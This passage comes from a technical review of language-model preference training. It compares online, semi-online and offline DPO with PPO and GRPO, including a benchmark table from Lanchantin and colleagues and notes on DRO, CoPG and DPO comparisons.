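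Researchers tested whether training on more recent responses helps by rewarding language models according to the length of their answers. PPO learned faster with more recent responses when the shortest possible answer, which the reference model seldom produced, earned the highest reward. The age of the responses made little difference when answers of about average length earned the most. More recent responses gave a larger advantage when most of the preference data came from a different distribution from the reference model's. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, two other algorithms also did better with more recent responses.

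Training on a response more than once was less harmful than training on an old one. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's clipping. They also found that methods that lower the probability of bad responses, such as DPO and IPO, generally beat methods that only imitate good ones. Fresh responses added a further benefit, so combining them with a pairwise loss should work better than using either alone.

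### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how recent the model that generates the training responses has to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, which they replaced with the current model every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s=1$ and offline when the copy is never replaced. They compared these versions with fully online GRPO.

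For mathematics, a program checked each answer, and DPO learned from a random correct answer paired with a random wrong one. For instruction-following, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 user prompts, and DPO learned from the best and worst responses to each prompt. The chat scores below come from GPT-4-1106 for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Method | Updates between copies | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
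|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never replaced | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark, although its training responses came from the starting model. On mathematics, replacing the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 updates ($s=100$) was enough to recover the rest. This is more efficient because the hardware can generate all the responses for those 100 updates in parallel. On instruction-following, training with $s=100$ was too unstable with the settings the researchers used, and 32 updates already amounted to a full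 pass over the data, so they tested only $s=5$ and $s=10$.

Models trained with online DPO and GRPO performed equally well on mathematics, within the margin of error. On instruction-following, DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard, so if only one of these benchmarks had been used, the method that appeared better would have depended on which one it was.

The mathematics results provide little evidence on whether numerical scores help. Every answer earned 0 or 1, so the reward gap in every DPO pair was 1 and the ranking contained the same information as the scores. On instruction-following, GRPO used the reward model's scores, while DPO used only which response was best and which was worst. The results were mixed, so they don't clearly support keeping the scores, but GRPO differs from DPO in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

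Lanchantin and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from using every combination of correct and wrong answers instead of one pair, or from adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. A supervised term on the preferred responses, a common remedy when DPO makes them less likely, did not help either. They explain that the probability of those responses did not fall much in their runs. Fresh data may therefore prevent some of the displacement seen in offline training, although Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that responses from the initial model alone are not enough to prevent it.

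During online training on mathematics, the model's next-token choices became much less varied under both DPO and GRPO. Response length could also collapse if the reference policy stayed fixed while the generating copy changed, and accuracy fell with it. Replacing the reference as well made this collapse less likely, but it also changes the objective, as in REBEL.

The choice of training tasks affected the models more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts raised it to 57.3% and gave slightly better chat scores than training on chat prompts alone. A comparison of losses that reports only chat benchmarks would not show the drop in math accuracy.

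### Comparisons that include scores

Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Lanchantin and colleagues tested DRO, KTO or CoPG. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Its baselines include DPO, IPO and SimPO, which learn from rankings, and Distilled DPO, which uses essentially the same loss as CoPG, a squared loss that fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two ratings. The paper also tests methods that combine rankings with ratings, but its baselines do not appear to include a single-response method such as DRO.

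No published study appears to compare DRO-V, CoPG and DPO on equal terms at any scale. *ShiQ* comes closest, since Clavier and colleagues ran DPO, CoPG and DRO on the same dialogue data, but they used DRO's variance form instead of DRO-V.

A controlled comparison would need several scored responses to each prompt, so that DRO's value network could learn how prompts differ. It would also need separate tuning of $\beta$ and the learning rate for each method. It should include DPO with soft labels computed from the scores, so that every method has the same information.
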